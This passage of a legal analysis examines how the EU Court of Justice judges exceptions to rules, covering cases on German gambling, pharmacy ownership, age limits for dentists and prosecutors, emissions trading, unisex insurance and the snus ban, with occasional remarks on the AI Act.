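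The companies had some basis for arguing that German law was inconsistent. According to the CJEU's *Online games of chance* (2026), German law at the time generally prohibited online gambling but allowed sports betting, horse-race betting and certain lotteries. It banned virtual slot machines and secondary lotteries, in which customers bet on the official draw with a private company instead of buying a ticket. Germany also allowed slot machines in physical premises.

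The Court upheld the ban in principle. The ban aimed to steer gambling into supervised channels and counter illegal markets, and the permitted games did not prevent it from serving that aim. According to the CJEU's summary (2026), the Court distinguished sports betting from other online games because it appeals to fewer players and can happen only as often as sporting events do. People can play online casino games as often as they like, and the games may attract the whole public, especially the young. For slot machines in arcades, the Court relied on the special risks of the internet, much as in *Carmen Media*.

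This reasoning ranks games by risk, and Germany's rules came to broadly follow that ranking. In 2010, the Länder had a monopoly on sports betting, while the authorities allowed more slot machines and casinos, which were more addictive. By 2019, Germany allowed online sports betting and banned online games that people can play without a break. An exemption for a safer activity is much easier to defend than one for a more dangerous activity, even if both leave a rule incomplete.

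The distinction is imperfect. There is nearly always a match to bet on somewhere in the world, and online bookmakers take bets during play, so the sporting calendar limits betting less than it once did. Frequency also does little to explain the ban on secondary lotteries, since lottery draws take place at set times too. That ban rests more on the aim of keeping players within supervised channels.

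From 1 July 2021, Germany replaced the general ban with a system of prior approval. The Court held that this reform did not show the earlier ban had been inconsistent, although the companies could argue that a ban in June made little sense if online slot machines were safe enough to license in July. A government may begin with a ban and later license operators to draw players towards legal games, which is controlled expansion spread over several years. The transitional period, in which the authorities accepted operators likely to comply with the future law, did not show inconsistency either, because it served legal certainty during the change. In any case, it was only hypothetical that companies like these two would have qualified.

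This part of the ruling has a good practical reason. If every relaxation of a rule cast doubt on whether the rule had been justified before, governments would hesitate to relax anything, and companies that had ignored a ban could wait for a reform and then plead it as a defence. The expansion in *Carmen Media* was different because it took place alongside the monopoly, so the authorities were promoting one kind of gambling while restricting another in the name of the same aim.

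According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU rules online gambling licences carry no cross border protection*, operators with Maltese licences have no defence against prohibitions, void contracts or refund claims under German law. Tipico has nonetheless continued to argue that the old total ban had no basis in EU law. It did so, dpa-AFX reported, in a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled for 17 September 2026, in which a player sought to recover about €10,000 he had lost at the company's online casino.

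### Is the Court even-handed?

*Carmen Media*, *Digibet* and *European Lotto and Betting* all concerned Germany, and an operator could fairly complain that the results are hard to predict. Fifteen extra casinos and some looser rules on slot machines could help make a betting monopoly unlawful, but an entire Land's licensing of online casinos did not undermine the ban in the other Länder.

The usual reply is that countries may choose their own level of protection, because EU law does not harmonise gambling and attitudes to it vary with a country's morals, religion and culture. This fully answers some of the operators' arguments. Germany's ban does not become inconsistent because Malta licenses online slot machines or supervises the companies that run them, or because demand from German players is strong. A government worried about gambling might regard that demand as part of the problem.

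A country's freedom to choose its own level of protection is a weaker answer when the contradiction lies within its own policy. In *Stoß*, the CJEU said that national courts must ask whether a restriction can achieve its aim at the level of protection the country seeks. The court therefore holds the country to the level it chose. Germany could have decided to tolerate a fair amount of gambling addiction, and its slot machine policy would then have made sense, but it would have had trouble explaining why sports betting, which is less addictive, needed a state monopoly.

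Some of the unevenness comes from how the Court describes a law's aim. The German treaty of 2008 listed both preventing addiction and steering players into supervised channels. In 2010, the judges concentrated on addiction, so the growth in slot machines counted against Germany. In 2026, they gave more prominence to channelling, which made the later licensing of online casinos look like the next step in the same policy. Yet the argument for channelling in *Placanica* depended on an attractive legal alternative, and before July 2021 most Germans who wanted to play slots online had no legal website for it. The Court could point to arcades and to the other games that Germany allowed online, but it is doubtful that these would attract someone who wants to play slots online.

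The division of work between the Court and national courts adds to the uncertainty. In 2010, the Court described facts that could make a monopoly unsuitable but left German judges to decide whether it was, and different judges might weigh the same advertisements and casinos differently.

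## Pharmacies, dentists and prosecutors: the same exception judged against different aims

In the gambling cases, Germany did better when the Court put more weight on steering players into legal channels than on preventing addiction. Between 2009 and 2011 the Court decided three other German cases in which the choice of aim mattered even more. They concerned who may own a pharmacy, how long a dentist may treat publicly insured patients, and when a prosecutor must retire. Each rule had several exceptions, which the Court examined one at a time.

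### Who may own a pharmacy

German law allowed only pharmacists to own pharmacies. In 2006 the ministry in Saarland nevertheless licensed DocMorris, a Dutch mail-order company, to run a branch in Saarbrücken, on condition that the company hired a pharmacist to manage it. Several pharmacists and their associations sued. The ministry replied that it had to ignore the ownership rule because the rule breached freedom of establishment. Stanley points out in *A bitter pill* that a Member State's authorities rarely argue that its own law is invalid.

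The European Court of Justice upheld the rule, which aimed to ensure a reliable supply of good-quality medicines, in *Apothekerkammer des Saarlandes and Others* (2009), ten weeks after *Hartlauer*. Pharmacists also want to make a profit, but the Court presumed that their training and professional duties restrain this motive, since they could lose their career as well as their investment through misconduct. An outside owner might press its employed pharmacists to promote its own products, sell off old stock or cut costs, and patients often cannot tell that they are taking a medicine they do not need. Germany could act on this risk without waiting for proof that it was real.

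DocMorris and the Commission argued that the exceptions made the rule inconsistent. One exception let a pharmacist's heirs keep the pharmacy for up to 12 months, even if none of them was a pharmacist. The Court accepted this because it protected the family's property, the heirs had to pass the business to a pharmacist within that period, and a qualified pharmacist had to run it in the meantime.

The pharmacist's presence does little by itself to explain why the exception for heirs was acceptable, because DocMorris was offering the same safeguard. When the company and the Commission suggested it as a milder alternative to the ownership rule, the Court answered that employed pharmacists might find it hard to resist their employer's instructions. A pharmacist working for heirs could have the same difficulty. The time limit must therefore be the main reason. Heirs who must give up the business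 within a year have little time to reorganise it, whereas DocMorris wanted to keep its pharmacy.

Hospitals could also own pharmacies. The Court held that these supplied the hospitals themselves and so could not affect the supply of medicines to the general public. It added that there was no reason to assume that hospitals, which provide care, would seek profit at their patients' expense. This second argument is rather weak, because some hospital companies do exist to make a profit, and hospital patients need good medicines as much as pharmacy customers do. The first argument is stronger, because people who would have bought their medicines from DocMorris could not use a hospital's internal pharmacy instead. The exception therefore did not give hospitals access to the same market.

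Finally, a pharmacist could run up to three branches, each managed by another pharmacist. This was hardly an exception to the ownership rule, since the owner was still a pharmacist, but it loosened the requirement that owners manage their pharmacies personally. The Court relied on the supervision that remained, since the branches had to be in the same district as the main pharmacy or a neighbouring one, and the owner was still responsible for them and set their commercial policy.

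In *Hartlauer*, the exempt group practices could treat the same patients as the clinics, on the same scale and with no time limit. DocMorris wanted to own a pharmacy that was open to the public, with no time limit on its ownership, and none of the German exceptions allowed a non-pharmacist to do that.

### One age limit, three possible aims

Domnica Petersen turned 68 in April 2007. At the end of June she lost her authorisation to treat patients under Germany's statutory health insurance, which covered about 90% of the population. She had worked in that system as a "panel dentist" for 33 years. She could still treat private patients, because dentists faced no age limit for that work.

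In *Domnica Petersen v Berufungsausschuss für Zahnärzte für den Bezirk Westfalen-Lippe* (2010), the Court applied the consistency requirement from *Hartlauer*, although Petersen relied on an EU directive against age discrimination at work rather than on the free movement rules. The directive allows age limits that are necessary to protect health. It also allows age limits justified by a legitimate employment policy, if they are appropriate and necessary.

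It was unclear what this age limit was for. In passing the 1992 law that introduced it, the legislature blamed the growing number of doctors for the rising costs of public insurance, and did not want to reduce that number only by keeping young doctors out. Germany's Federal Social Court later defended the limit as a way to share work between the generations. The Federal Constitutional Court defended it as a protection for patients against older dentists whose work had declined, and thought it did not matter that the legislature had not mentioned this reason. The European Court of Justice tested the rule against all three aims.

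If the aim was to protect patients, the age limit failed because private dentists were exempt. Patients of a 70-year-old private dentist had no protection from the supposed decline in the dentist's work. The exemption had no time limit and was potentially open to every dentist. The Court also thought it probably affected a considerable number of patients, although nobody had supplied figures.

The same exemption did not undermine the other two aims. The state was financially responsible for the public system but not for private care, so an age limit meant to control public spending did not need to cover private dentists. Older dentists in private practice also did not take panel posts from younger ones.

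The finding on patient protection is stricter than it may look, because about nine in ten people were publicly insured and the age limit would arguably have been useful despite its gap. The Court was applying an exception to the ban on age discrimination, which it had to interpret strictly, and it asked whether a rule with such a broad gap could be "essential" for public health. A company challenging an ordinary economic restriction cannot count on the same strictness.

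The Court accepted the age limit's other exceptions under every aim. Dentists over 68 could work in areas with a shortage, or stand in for colleagues who were ill, on leave or in training. Publicly insured patients were then treated by the dentists the limit was supposed to protect them from. The Court saw no conflict, because the exceptions ensured that these patients got treatment at all. Treatment by an older dentist is presumably better than none. Since these exceptions applied only where dentists were lacking, they also could not create the surplus that worried the government.

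Dentists admitted before 1993 could also stay until they had completed 20 years in the system. This mainly helped dentists from the former East Germany, who would otherwise not have worked long enough to earn a pension. The Court accepted the exception because it covered a closed group and would eventually expire. The Court was generous about what counts as temporary, since a dentist admitted in 1992 at 55 could stay until 75.

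The Court concluded that the age limit was unlawful if its only aim was to protect patients from ageing dentists, but could be lawful if it served either of the other aims. The German court had to find out why Germany had kept it.

### Prosecutors who stay past 65

Gerhard Fuchs and Peter Köhler were state prosecutors in Hesse, where civil servants retired at 65. Both reached that age in 2009 and asked to work for another year. The law allowed extensions of up to a year at a time, until age 68, if they were "in the interests of the service". The ministry said that extending the two prosecutors' employment did not meet that condition.

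The retirement age was originally based on a presumption that nobody was fit to work after 65. By the time of the hearing, Hesse and the German government had abandoned that presumption and said the main purpose was a balanced mix of ages, which would open posts to younger prosecutors, make staffing easier to plan and avoid disputes about whether older colleagues were still fit to work. In *Fuchs (Social policy)* (2011), the Court accepted the new justification because a government may change its reasons for keeping a law.

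The new aim made the exceptions much easier to defend. The Frankfurt court that referred the case had observed that if prosecutors became unfit at 65, it would be odd to let some handle criminal cases until 68. Mayors and other directly elected officials could even serve until 71. But letting a few prosecutors stay a little longer does not defeat the aim of making room for younger people.

The Court then said that exceptions can undermine a law's consistency, especially if they are so broad that they produce "a result contrary to the objective". It cited the private dentists in *Petersen* as an example. Prosecutors in Hesse could work past 65 only if they asked for an extension, which was meant to let them finish an ongoing criminal case so that nobody had to take it over midway. The Court thought this exception made a rigid rule work better. It took the same view of letting teachers stay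 until the end of the school year and officials finish their term.

The judges relied on the conditions for an extension, as they had relied on the heirs' 12-month deadline in the pharmacy case, and did not ask how many prosecutors actually stayed on. Narrow, supervised or temporary exceptions tend to survive partly because their terms limit the damage they can do, so a court can be fairly confident about their effect without statistics. The approach is less reliable when officials decide how far an exception goes. A ministry could have made Hesse's rule meaningless, without changing its wording, by finding every extension to be in the interests of the service.

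The Frankfurt court also thought it contradictory to cut the pensions of prosecutors who left at 60 or 63 while forcing out those who wanted to stay past 65. The Court of Justice replied that both rules helped the authorities plan for departures at 65. The Frankfurt court further objected that the federal government and several Länder were already raising their retirement ages to 67. The Court of Justice answered that such changes take time and that the Länder may move at different speeds. It accepted regional differences again in *Digibet*.

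The Court was also lenient about the evidence that compulsory retirement brings in younger prosecutors. The Frankfurt court had cited recent studies that found no correlation between compulsory retirement and the entry of younger people, and noted that Hesse did not always fill the vacancies. The Court of Justice required Hesse to provide evidence, not just general claims, but allowed that evidence to include forecasts that might turn out wrong. The measure only had to "not appear unreasonable". Daniel Barnett Employment Law's *Compulsory retirement age ECJ judgment* (2011) objected that reasonable and proportionate are not quite the same.

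### Can a government rescue a rule by restating its aim?

If consistency depends on the aim, a government could wait until someone sues and then pick whichever aim fits its exceptions. *Fuchs* lends some support to this objection, because the Court allows governments to rely on an aim the law does not state, on several aims at once, or on a fallback aim, and to replace the original aim with a new one. The extensions would have been hard to reconcile with Hesse's old justification but fit easily with its new one.

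But the aim has to be real, and where a law does not state it, judges must be able to identify it from the context. In *Petersen*, the Court left the German court to find out why the limit was still in force. The UK Supreme Court reviewed these rulings in *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes (A Partnership)*, which concerned a solicitor whose firm made him retire after his 65th birthday. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a court must identify the actual aim, even if nobody had expressed or realised it when the rule was adopted. A court therefore cannot accept an aim that a lawyer made up for the hearing, but it has considerable freedom to identify the aim in hindsight.

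The AI Act should make it harder for the EU institutions to add a new aim when defending an exemption, because it lists its aims in Article 1 and explains its provisions in a long preamble. The institutions could still choose which of the listed aims to stress.

Some aims cannot justify an exception at all. The Frankfurt court suspected that Hesse only wanted to save money, which Hesse denied. The Court of Justice said that governments may consider budgets in their social policy, but that savings alone cannot justify age discrimination under the directive's employment policy exception. In *Petersen*, however, it had accepted public spending as a justification, because serious harm to the insurance system's finances could endanger public health. The two justifications are similar enough that a well-advised government would probably present its savings as protecting public health.

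A new aim also has to fit the facts. In *Petersen*, the aim of sharing posts could justify the age limit only if there were too many panel dentists, or a latent risk of too many. Germany had abolished its regional quotas for dentists from January 2007, and the Dortmund court that referred the case believed the surplus had ended. If that court was right and saw no risk of another surplus, the age limit could have failed under this aim too, despite being consistent with it.

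Hungary relied on an aim much like Hesse's and lost. According to the European Court of Justice's *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (2012), Hungary had allowed judges, prosecutors and notaries to work until 70, but lowered the retirement age to 62 from January 2012. Hungary said it wanted to standardise retirement ages across the public service and create a better balance of ages in the justice system.

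The sudden departures would open many posts to young lawyers at once. But Hungary also planned to raise the retirement age gradually from 62 to 65, which would slow later departures. According to a passage of the judgment quoted by Courthouse News, young lawyers' chances of entering the profession would then get worse, so the measure did not suit the aim of a balanced age structure. The measure did suit the aim of standardising retirement ages, but agediscrimination.info's *Commission v Hungary* notes that Hungary gave no evidence of why it had to cut the age by eight years so abruptly. Restating a rule's aim can therefore help it pass the suitability test, but the rule can still fail on necessity.

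Naming more aims does not always help either. The UK Supreme Court's review includes *Hütter*, in which a public employer ignored work done before the age of 18 when setting pay. The government wanted both to avoid discouraging pupils from staying in school and to help young apprentices into jobs. The Court of Justice found these aims contradictory and the rule unsuitable. In *Prigge*, a collective agreement ended Lufthansa pilots' employment at a fixed age. Air safety could not justify this because neither national nor international rules treated an absolute ban at that age as necessary.

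Mulder (2018), in *Unity and Diversity in the European Union's Internal Market Case Law*, gives a more favourable account of this freedom to choose. He reads the free movement cases as leaving Member States largely in control of their aims and level of protection, provided that their rules are transparent, systematic and coherent. He distinguishes a measure's "inherent" suitability (its connection to its own aim) from its "external" suitability (its fit with the surrounding rules), and traces the external test to *Hartlauer*. On this view, letting a government explain what a rule is for is part of respecting its choices. But Mulder wonders whether such standards covertly influence what governments choose, because some policies are easier to defend in court. *Petersen*, although a discrimination case, gives this worry some support, since Germany could defend its age limit more easily as a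 way to control spending than to protect patients.

A government that wants to keep a protective aim can extend the rule instead, as Austria did after *Hartlauer*. DrBicuspid's *Germany grapples with age limits for dentists* said that, after the ruling on dentists, Germany could still consider an age limit for all dentists, including private ones. By then, the German government had told the Court that it was about to abolish the existing limit.

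## Emissions trading, tobacco and insurance: exceptions in the EU's own laws

The rules on clinics, betting, pharmacies and dentists were national laws, which the European Court of Justice reviews more strictly than EU laws such as the AI Act. Between 2008 and 2018, the Court rejected challenges to a climate scheme that covered steel but not aluminium and to a ban on snus that left cigarettes legal, but it upheld a challenge to an insurance rule that let Member States opt out.

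### A lighter standard of review

The Court allows the EU legislature broad discretion in areas that involve political, economic and social choices and complex assessments. A law there fails the proportionality test only if it is manifestly inappropriate to its aim. After losing the snus case, the tobacco company Swedish Match noted that this discretion also extends to the basic facts on which a law rests. A challenger who produces conflicting studies has therefore usually shown only that the facts are in dispute, and the legislature may decide which evidence to accept.

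It is less clear whether the consistency requirement binds the EU legislature. In the insurance case, the Court came close to saying that it does. It held that once the EU decides to act against sex discrimination, its action must contribute to the objective "in a coherent manner", although it may include transitional periods and "derogations of limited scope". The Court requires something similar of Member States. In the snus case, however, the Court answered a complaint about inconsistency by referring back to its findings on equal treatment. The requirement therefore seems to apply, but mainly through the principle of equal treatment, which allows differences that have an objective reason.

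Consistency and equal treatment can lead to different answers. Suppose the seaside town exempted the restaurant from its ban on glass bottles because the town's only inspector had no time to go there. That might be an objective reason for the difference, but bathers would still buy glass bottles there. Under equal treatment, a legislature can cite practical difficulties to explain a gap in a law, even though they don't make the law more effective.

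### Steel, aluminium and plastics

Practical difficulties decided the leading case, which concerned the EU's emissions trading scheme. From 1 January 2005, power stations, steelworks and certain other plants needed a permit to emit carbon dioxide. Each year their operators had to hand over one allowance for every tonne emitted. For each missing allowance, they faced a €100 penalty and still owed the allowance. Governments gave out at least 95% of the allowances free in the first three years. A plant that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that could not.

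Several steel companies asked the French authorities to stop applying the scheme to their sector. When they got no answer, they sued in the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. It rejected their complaints about property rights and the freedom to run a business but took the one about equal treatment seriously. Aluminium and plastics producers emitted the same gases as steelmakers and made products that could replace some steel, yet the scheme covered neither industry. The Conseil d'État asked the Court of Justice whether this made the directive behind the scheme invalid.

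The Grand Chamber answered in *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2008), and its first findings favoured the steel companies. It held that sectors must be compared in light of the law's purpose, and that these sectors were comparable. The law's ultimate aim was to protect the climate, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a steelworks or an aluminium smelter. Any sector that emits greenhouse gases could also take part in the trading. A wider scheme would probably have been cheaper overall, because trading saves the most money when some companies can cut emissions at much lower cost than others.

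The judges also said that competition between the sectors was not decisive. It had mattered in the Austrian clinics case because Austria wanted to protect contracted dentists from it, but it has little to do with how much a tonne of gas warms the planet. The amount that each sector emitted was not essential to the comparison either. This helped the steel companies at first, but the judges returned to the amounts when they considered justification.

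The EU institutions also argued that the scheme did not put steel at a disadvantage, because the excluded sectors would have to help meet the EU's climate commitments through national measures that might well cost them more. The Court rejected this because steelmakers had duties under EU law that aluminium and plastics producers did not, and national measures that EU law did not determine could not make up for the difference. So an EU institution that defends a gap by pointing to equivalent protection elsewhere has a better argument if that protection is also in EU law, as with the machinery rules that will replace part of the AI Act's regime.

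### Why the Court accepted the gap

The legislature then had to justify the difference, and it relied mainly on emissions figures and the number of installations. In 1990, the steel sector directly emitted 174.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, against 26.2 million for chemicals (which include plastics) and 16.2 million for non-ferrous metals (which include aluminium). The scheme covered about 10,000 installations, which produced nearly half of the EU's carbon dioxide emissions. The chemical sector alone had about 34,000 installations. Including it would have more than quadrupled the number of installations while adding emissions equal to only about 15% of steel's.

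The Court accepted that so many participants might have disrupted a new and complicated scheme. For aluminium and the other non-ferrous metals, it relied on the difference in emissions, since the steel sector emitted nearly eleven times as much.

The steel companies had good replies to both points. On chemicals, they said that just 96 installations produced nearly 59% of the sector's carbon dioxide, so the EU could have included the large plants and left out the rest. The Court answered that the statistics counted "facilities", meaning industrial sites that might each contain several installations, so it could not verify that only a few installations produced most of the emissions.

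This answer is correct but rather technical. Even if each site had contained 50 installations, the total would have been 4,800, a small part of the 34,000 that the legislature was worried about. The Court had a better answer in reserve, which was that the legislature did not have to set an emissions threshold for every sector. It could choose whole sectors instead when it launched the scheme. (The AI Act does use a numerical threshold to decide which models carry the heaviest duties.)

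On aluminium, the companies pointed out that the scheme covered the pulp and paper industry. According to the legislature's own source, that industry emitted only 10.6 million tonnes, less than non-ferrous metals. The judges recorded this argument but never answered it directly. They compared non-ferrous metals only with steel and found the difference "so substantial" that it justified the exclusion. They added that the legislature did not have to count indirect emissions, such as those from generating a smelter's electricity.

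Under the test in *Hartlauer*, the comparison with the paper industry would have been awkward for the legislature, because if low emissions were the reason for leaving out aluminium, they should also have been a reason for leaving out paper. Perhaps the number of aluminium plants or some other factor explained the difference, but the judgment gives no figure for the plants. In *Hartlauer*, gaps of this kind in the evidence counted against the Austrian government. In *Arcelor*, the legislature formally had to prove its case, but for chemicals it was enough that the judges could not rule out disruption.

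The Court also did not consider displacement, although the Conseil d'État had mentioned that customers could replace some steel with other materials. If customers had switched to aluminium to avoid the cost of allowances, some emissions would have moved outside the scheme instead of disappearing. This effect was probably small in the early years, when nearly all allowances were free. It would matter more if steel prices reflected the full cost of allowances.

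### The conditions for regulating step by step

*Arcelor* is the main authority for the step-by-step approach. The Court allows it when the legislature is setting up or restructuring a complex system and wants to learn from experience. But the approach is subject to conditions, and even the first stage has to meet them.

The legislature must choose what to cover by objective criteria that suit the law's aim, using the technical and scientific information available when it adopts the law. It cannot start with whichever industry is politically easiest and promise to deal with the others later. If someone challenges its choice, the legislature must show the Court its criteria and provide enough information to verify that they exist. In *Arcelor*, it did so with an economic study from March 2001, more than two years before the EU adopted the directive.

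The legislature must also review the law at reasonable intervals, including which sectors it covers. The emissions directive already provided for this by requiring the Commission to report by 30 June 2006 and to consider adding chemicals, aluminium and transport. In January 2008, the Commission proposed extending the scheme to the chemical industry and aluminium, among others. Because this proposal came before the judges upheld the exclusion of these sectors that December, the legislature's claim to be proceeding in steps was much easier to believe.

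A duty to review the scheme does not oblige the legislature to extend it, and the Court did not say what would happen if the legislature reviewed a gap and kept it. But the Court limited its findings on chemicals and non-ferrous metals to the first stage of the scheme, and the reasons it accepted become less convincing with time. After ten years, the scheme is no longer new, and its administrators should be able to handle more plants. A legislature that wanted to keep the gap at that point would need a different reason, such as the cost of monitoring small emitters.

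The judges also limited the legislature's discretion by saying that its choice must not produce results "manifestly less appropriate" than those of other suitable measures. The steel companies had in effect proposed such a measure, a threshold for large chemical plants. They failed even though the figures supported them, which suggests that this limit will rarely help a challenger.

### An insurance exception with no end date

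In 2004, the EU adopted a directive on equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services. It barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums, or paying them different benefits, under new contracts made after 21 December 2007. But the next paragraph let Member States permit such differences if reliable statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Only Member States that did not already have a unisex rule could use this option, and they had to decide by the same date.

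Belgium used the option for life insurance. A consumer organisation, Test-Achats, and two individuals challenged the Belgian law in the country's constitutional court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the option itself was valid. On 1 March 2011, the Grand Chamber ruled the option invalid in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*.

The Council, which had adopted the directive, argued that men and women were not comparable for insurance purposes because their statistical risks differ. Women live longer on average, for example, and men cause more of the serious road accidents. The Court relied on the directive itself, without discussing these statistics. The directive laid down a unisex rule and described the option as a set of "exemptions" from it. It was therefore based on the premise that men and women were in comparable situations,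 since the legislature would have had no reason to require equal premiums if it had believed otherwise.

The judges accepted that the EU could introduce equal premiums gradually, since pricing by sex was widespread when it adopted the directive. They objected to the lack of an end date. Member States that used the option had to review it after five years, but nothing required them to give it up, so insurers might have kept charging men and women different premiums indefinitely. The Court held that such an exemption "works against the achievement of the objective of equal treatment". It declared the option invalid from 21 December 2012, which gave insurers almost 22 months to adapt.

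Like the emissions scheme, the insurance rule had a review clause, but the Court still struck down its exception. This is partly because excluding aluminium left some emissions unregulated without making the scheme pointless for steel, whereas the insurance option allowed exactly what the directive prohibited. Any country could also use the option for the main kinds of insurance, so it was hardly a derogation "of limited scope".

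The right at stake also matters. Equality between men and women is a fundamental right under the Charter, while steelmakers had no comparable right to the same treatment as aluminium producers. Advocate General Kokott (2010), in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, gave this much more weight than the Court did. She argued that insurers were using sex as a convenient substitute for factors that affect risk more directly, such as diet, work and smoking, and that the difficulty of measuring these could not justify discrimination. In *Arcelor*, the Court had accepted administrative difficulty as a justification. A company that wanted to use *Test-Achats* against an exemption in economic legislation would have to explain why the Court should be equally strict when the exemption does not involve sex or race.

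### Leaving a sector out, or exempting it later

Kokott also accepted that the Council could in principle have left insurance out of the directive altogether, provided it did not act arbitrarily. But once it decided to legislate on insurance, its rules had to satisfy the principle of equal treatment. The Council could not avoid review of partial regulation by arguing that it could have left insurance unregulated.

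This creates an odd incentive for legislatures, because a law may be safer from legal challenge if it excludes a whole sector at the start than if it includes the sector and then adds an open-ended exception. The exclusion protects fewer people, but the exception contradicts the law's own stated terms. *Arcelor* shows that an exclusion at the start still needs an objective reason, which weakens this incentive. Even so, drafting can affect how open a gap is to challenge when the effect on the public is much the same.

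The steel companies had hoped to escape the trading scheme because others were outside it, whereas Test-Achats wanted the exception removed so that the rule would apply to everyone, and it succeeded. Kokott had checked that the Court could remove the exception without rewriting the rest of the directive, and nobody at the hearing disputed this. An EU court that finds an exemption unlawful can therefore sometimes strike it out and keep the rest of the law. As with Austria's reform after *Hartlauer*, a regulated company would then keep the same duties.

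### Banning snus but not cigarettes

Snus is moist tobacco, usually in a small sachet, that people place between the gum and the lip. It is popular in Sweden, which secured an exemption from the EU's ban when it joined. The Court upheld the ban in 2004, and the EU kept it in the Tobacco Products Directive of 2014. Swedish Match, which makes snus, then challenged the ban again in the English High Court, with support from the New Nicotine Alliance, a charity that promotes less harmful alternatives to smoking.

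Swedish Match argued that the EU could hardly justify banning snus as a precaution while allowing more toxic tobacco products. The Court upheld the ban in *Swedish Match AB v Secretary of State for Health* (2018). As Delhomme (2019) explains in *The Ban on Tobacco for Oral Use Upheld*, nobody seriously disputed that snus is less harmful than smoking. The uncertainty was about what people would do if snus became legal. Smokers might switch to it and be better off, or young people who would never have smoked might take it up and perhaps move on to cigarettes. The judges held that, given this uncertainty, the ban was not manifestly inappropriate for protecting health.

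Delhomme observes that the Court applied the precautionary principle to uncertainty about whether a policy would work, as well as to the dangers of a product. That makes the principle much more useful to a legislature, because there is nearly always some doubt about how people will respond to a ban. He adds that some of the doubt came from acting at EU level. Swedish Match relied on studies from Sweden and Norway, but even good studies from two countries may not show how people elsewhere in the EU would behave.

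The Court dealt with the inconsistency briefly, by referring to the differences it had already found between snus and other products. The Advocate General had given fuller reasons, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-151/17* (2018). Unlike cigarettes, snus was new to most of the EU market, so a ban could prevent a new source of addiction, especially among the young. A ban on cigarettes would most likely create a black market. Chewing tobacco was neither new nor especially attractive to young people. Electronic cigarettes contain no tobacco and burn nothing, and they were so new that their risks still needed clarification.

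Novelty was a reason to ban snus, but it was also part of the reason for not banning electronic cigarettes, even though a precautionary legislature might have worried more about a product whose risks it did not yet know. Snus was still a novelty in most Member States in 2018 largely because the EU had kept it off the market.

### Can the snus ruling be squared with *Hartlauer*?

In *Hartlauer*, the exempt group practices could do roughly as much damage as the clinics, which was enough to make the Austrian rule inconsistent. Cigarettes do more damage than snus. If the Court had compared the two products by their effect on health, as it compared the two kinds of dental business by their effect on the market, the snus ban would have looked harder to defend than Austria's rule.

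The comparison is worse for the EU when it includes the risk that a law shifts people towards what it exempts. In *Hartlauer*, the Court needed no proof that patients had moved from clinics to group practices. In the snus case, the New Nicotine Alliance argued that the ban was unsuitable because it kept a less toxic product from people who wanted to avoid cigarettes. If that is right, the ban leaves some smokers with the more dangerous product and so harms the health it is meant to protect. The Court treated this possibility as one part of an uncertain assessment that the legislature was entitled to make.

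Delhomme concedes that it seems "prima facie quite incoherent" to prohibit snus and not cigarettes, but he thinks the Court was right and should have explained itself better. His main reason is the risk of a black market. Millions of Europeans already smoke, so banning cigarettes could do more harm than good, whereas most EU countries have hardly any snus users who would look for illegal supplies.

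That is a good explanation of why cigarettes are legal, but not of why snus should be illegal, because a product can be easy to ban without the ban improving anyone's health. To justify banning snus, the EU needed its second argument, about the risk to young people. Together, the two arguments support a coherent policy of tolerating an old habit that the legislature cannot eliminate and preventing a new one from spreading. Austria never offered such an explanation for its group practices, so the two judgments do not flatly contradict each other.

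They are still hard to reconcile on proof. Austria lost largely because it had not shown that its distinction mattered. The EU won although nobody knew whether lifting the ban would lead to more disease or less. If a Member State had defended a national ban with the same evidence, the result would have been much less certain.

A further difficulty is that a company that thinks the legislature has drawn the wrong lesson from new evidence will find it difficult to get a court to agree, even though *Arcelor* obliges the legislature to review a new scheme as it gains experience. The case review *Swedish Match 2018*, in the journal *Legal Issues of Economic Integration*, notes that Swedish Match relied on research that appeared after the EU adopted the directive. It reads the ruling as an implicit statement about the division of powers between the Court and the legislature. Swedish Match itself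 concluded that removing the ban was now essentially a political matter.

### Should the EU have an easier test than its members?

There are reasons to review national laws more strictly than EU laws. A national parliament may be tempted to burden foreign companies, whose owners and workers cannot vote for it, so the Court has reason to check closely who is exempt. This concern is weaker for EU laws because the European Parliament and the Council represent the whole EU. Striking down an EU law can also bring back the differences between national laws that it was meant to remove. The Court relied on this in the snus case, since Member States would probably have adopted different rules if the ban had ended.

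The first reason is less convincing when a gap favours one industry over another. Aluminium producers could lobby in Brussels just as well as Austrian dentists could in Vienna, and it does little to help a steel company that loses out to them that both industries operate across Europe. An exemption obtained by lobbying is no more likely to serve the law's aim when the EU adopts it than when a member state does.

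Scholars differ on how the gap between the two standards is developing. Delhomme approves of the Court's restraint in the snus case and regrets that it does not show the same restraint towards national health measures. Harvey (2019), in *The Constitutional Court of a More Mature Legal Order*, argues that review of EU laws has become stricter since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009. On his account, the Court now varies how strictly it reviews EU laws and looks closely at those that seriously interfere with core constitutional principles. One of his examples is *Digital Rights Ireland*, in which the Court struck down an EU law on storing everyone's phone and internet records.

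Harvey also finds that the Court looks more closely at how the legislature reached its decision and what evidence it had. This fits the snus case, where the judges went through the scientific material in some detail before deferring to the legislature's conclusion. A challenger may therefore do better by showing that the legislature never examined an exemption than by arguing that it weighed the evidence badly. The conditions in *Arcelor* support such a challenge, because a legislature that never asked why it was leaving something out will struggle to show the Court that it used objective criteria.

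## When an exception defeats a rule: the test, its reasons and its critics

The Court of Justice has never set out a checklist for exceptions, but its judgments on clinics, gambling, pharmacies, retirement ages, emissions and tobacco keep coming back to four questions:

1. What is the rule for?
2. Does the exempt activity affect that aim in the same way as the regulated activity?
3. Does the exception cancel what the rule achieves?
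4. Is there a good reason for the difference, and who has to show it?

The test starts with the rule's aim because the answers to its other questions depend on it. In *Petersen*, private dentists were a fair comparator if the age limit was meant to protect patients, but irrelevant if it was meant to control public spending.

Whether an exception cancels the rule's benefit is the least settled of these points. The Court of Justice refers to exceptions that produce a result contrary to the objective. Harbo notes that the EFTA Court, which applies largely the same free movement rules to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, uses "run counter to" to mean inconsistent. Taken literally, this standard is hard to meet, because an exception that leaves part of a problem alone does not run counter to solving the rest. Yet Austria lost in *Hartlauer* even though no one showed that the exempted group practices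 had undone any of the rule's benefit.

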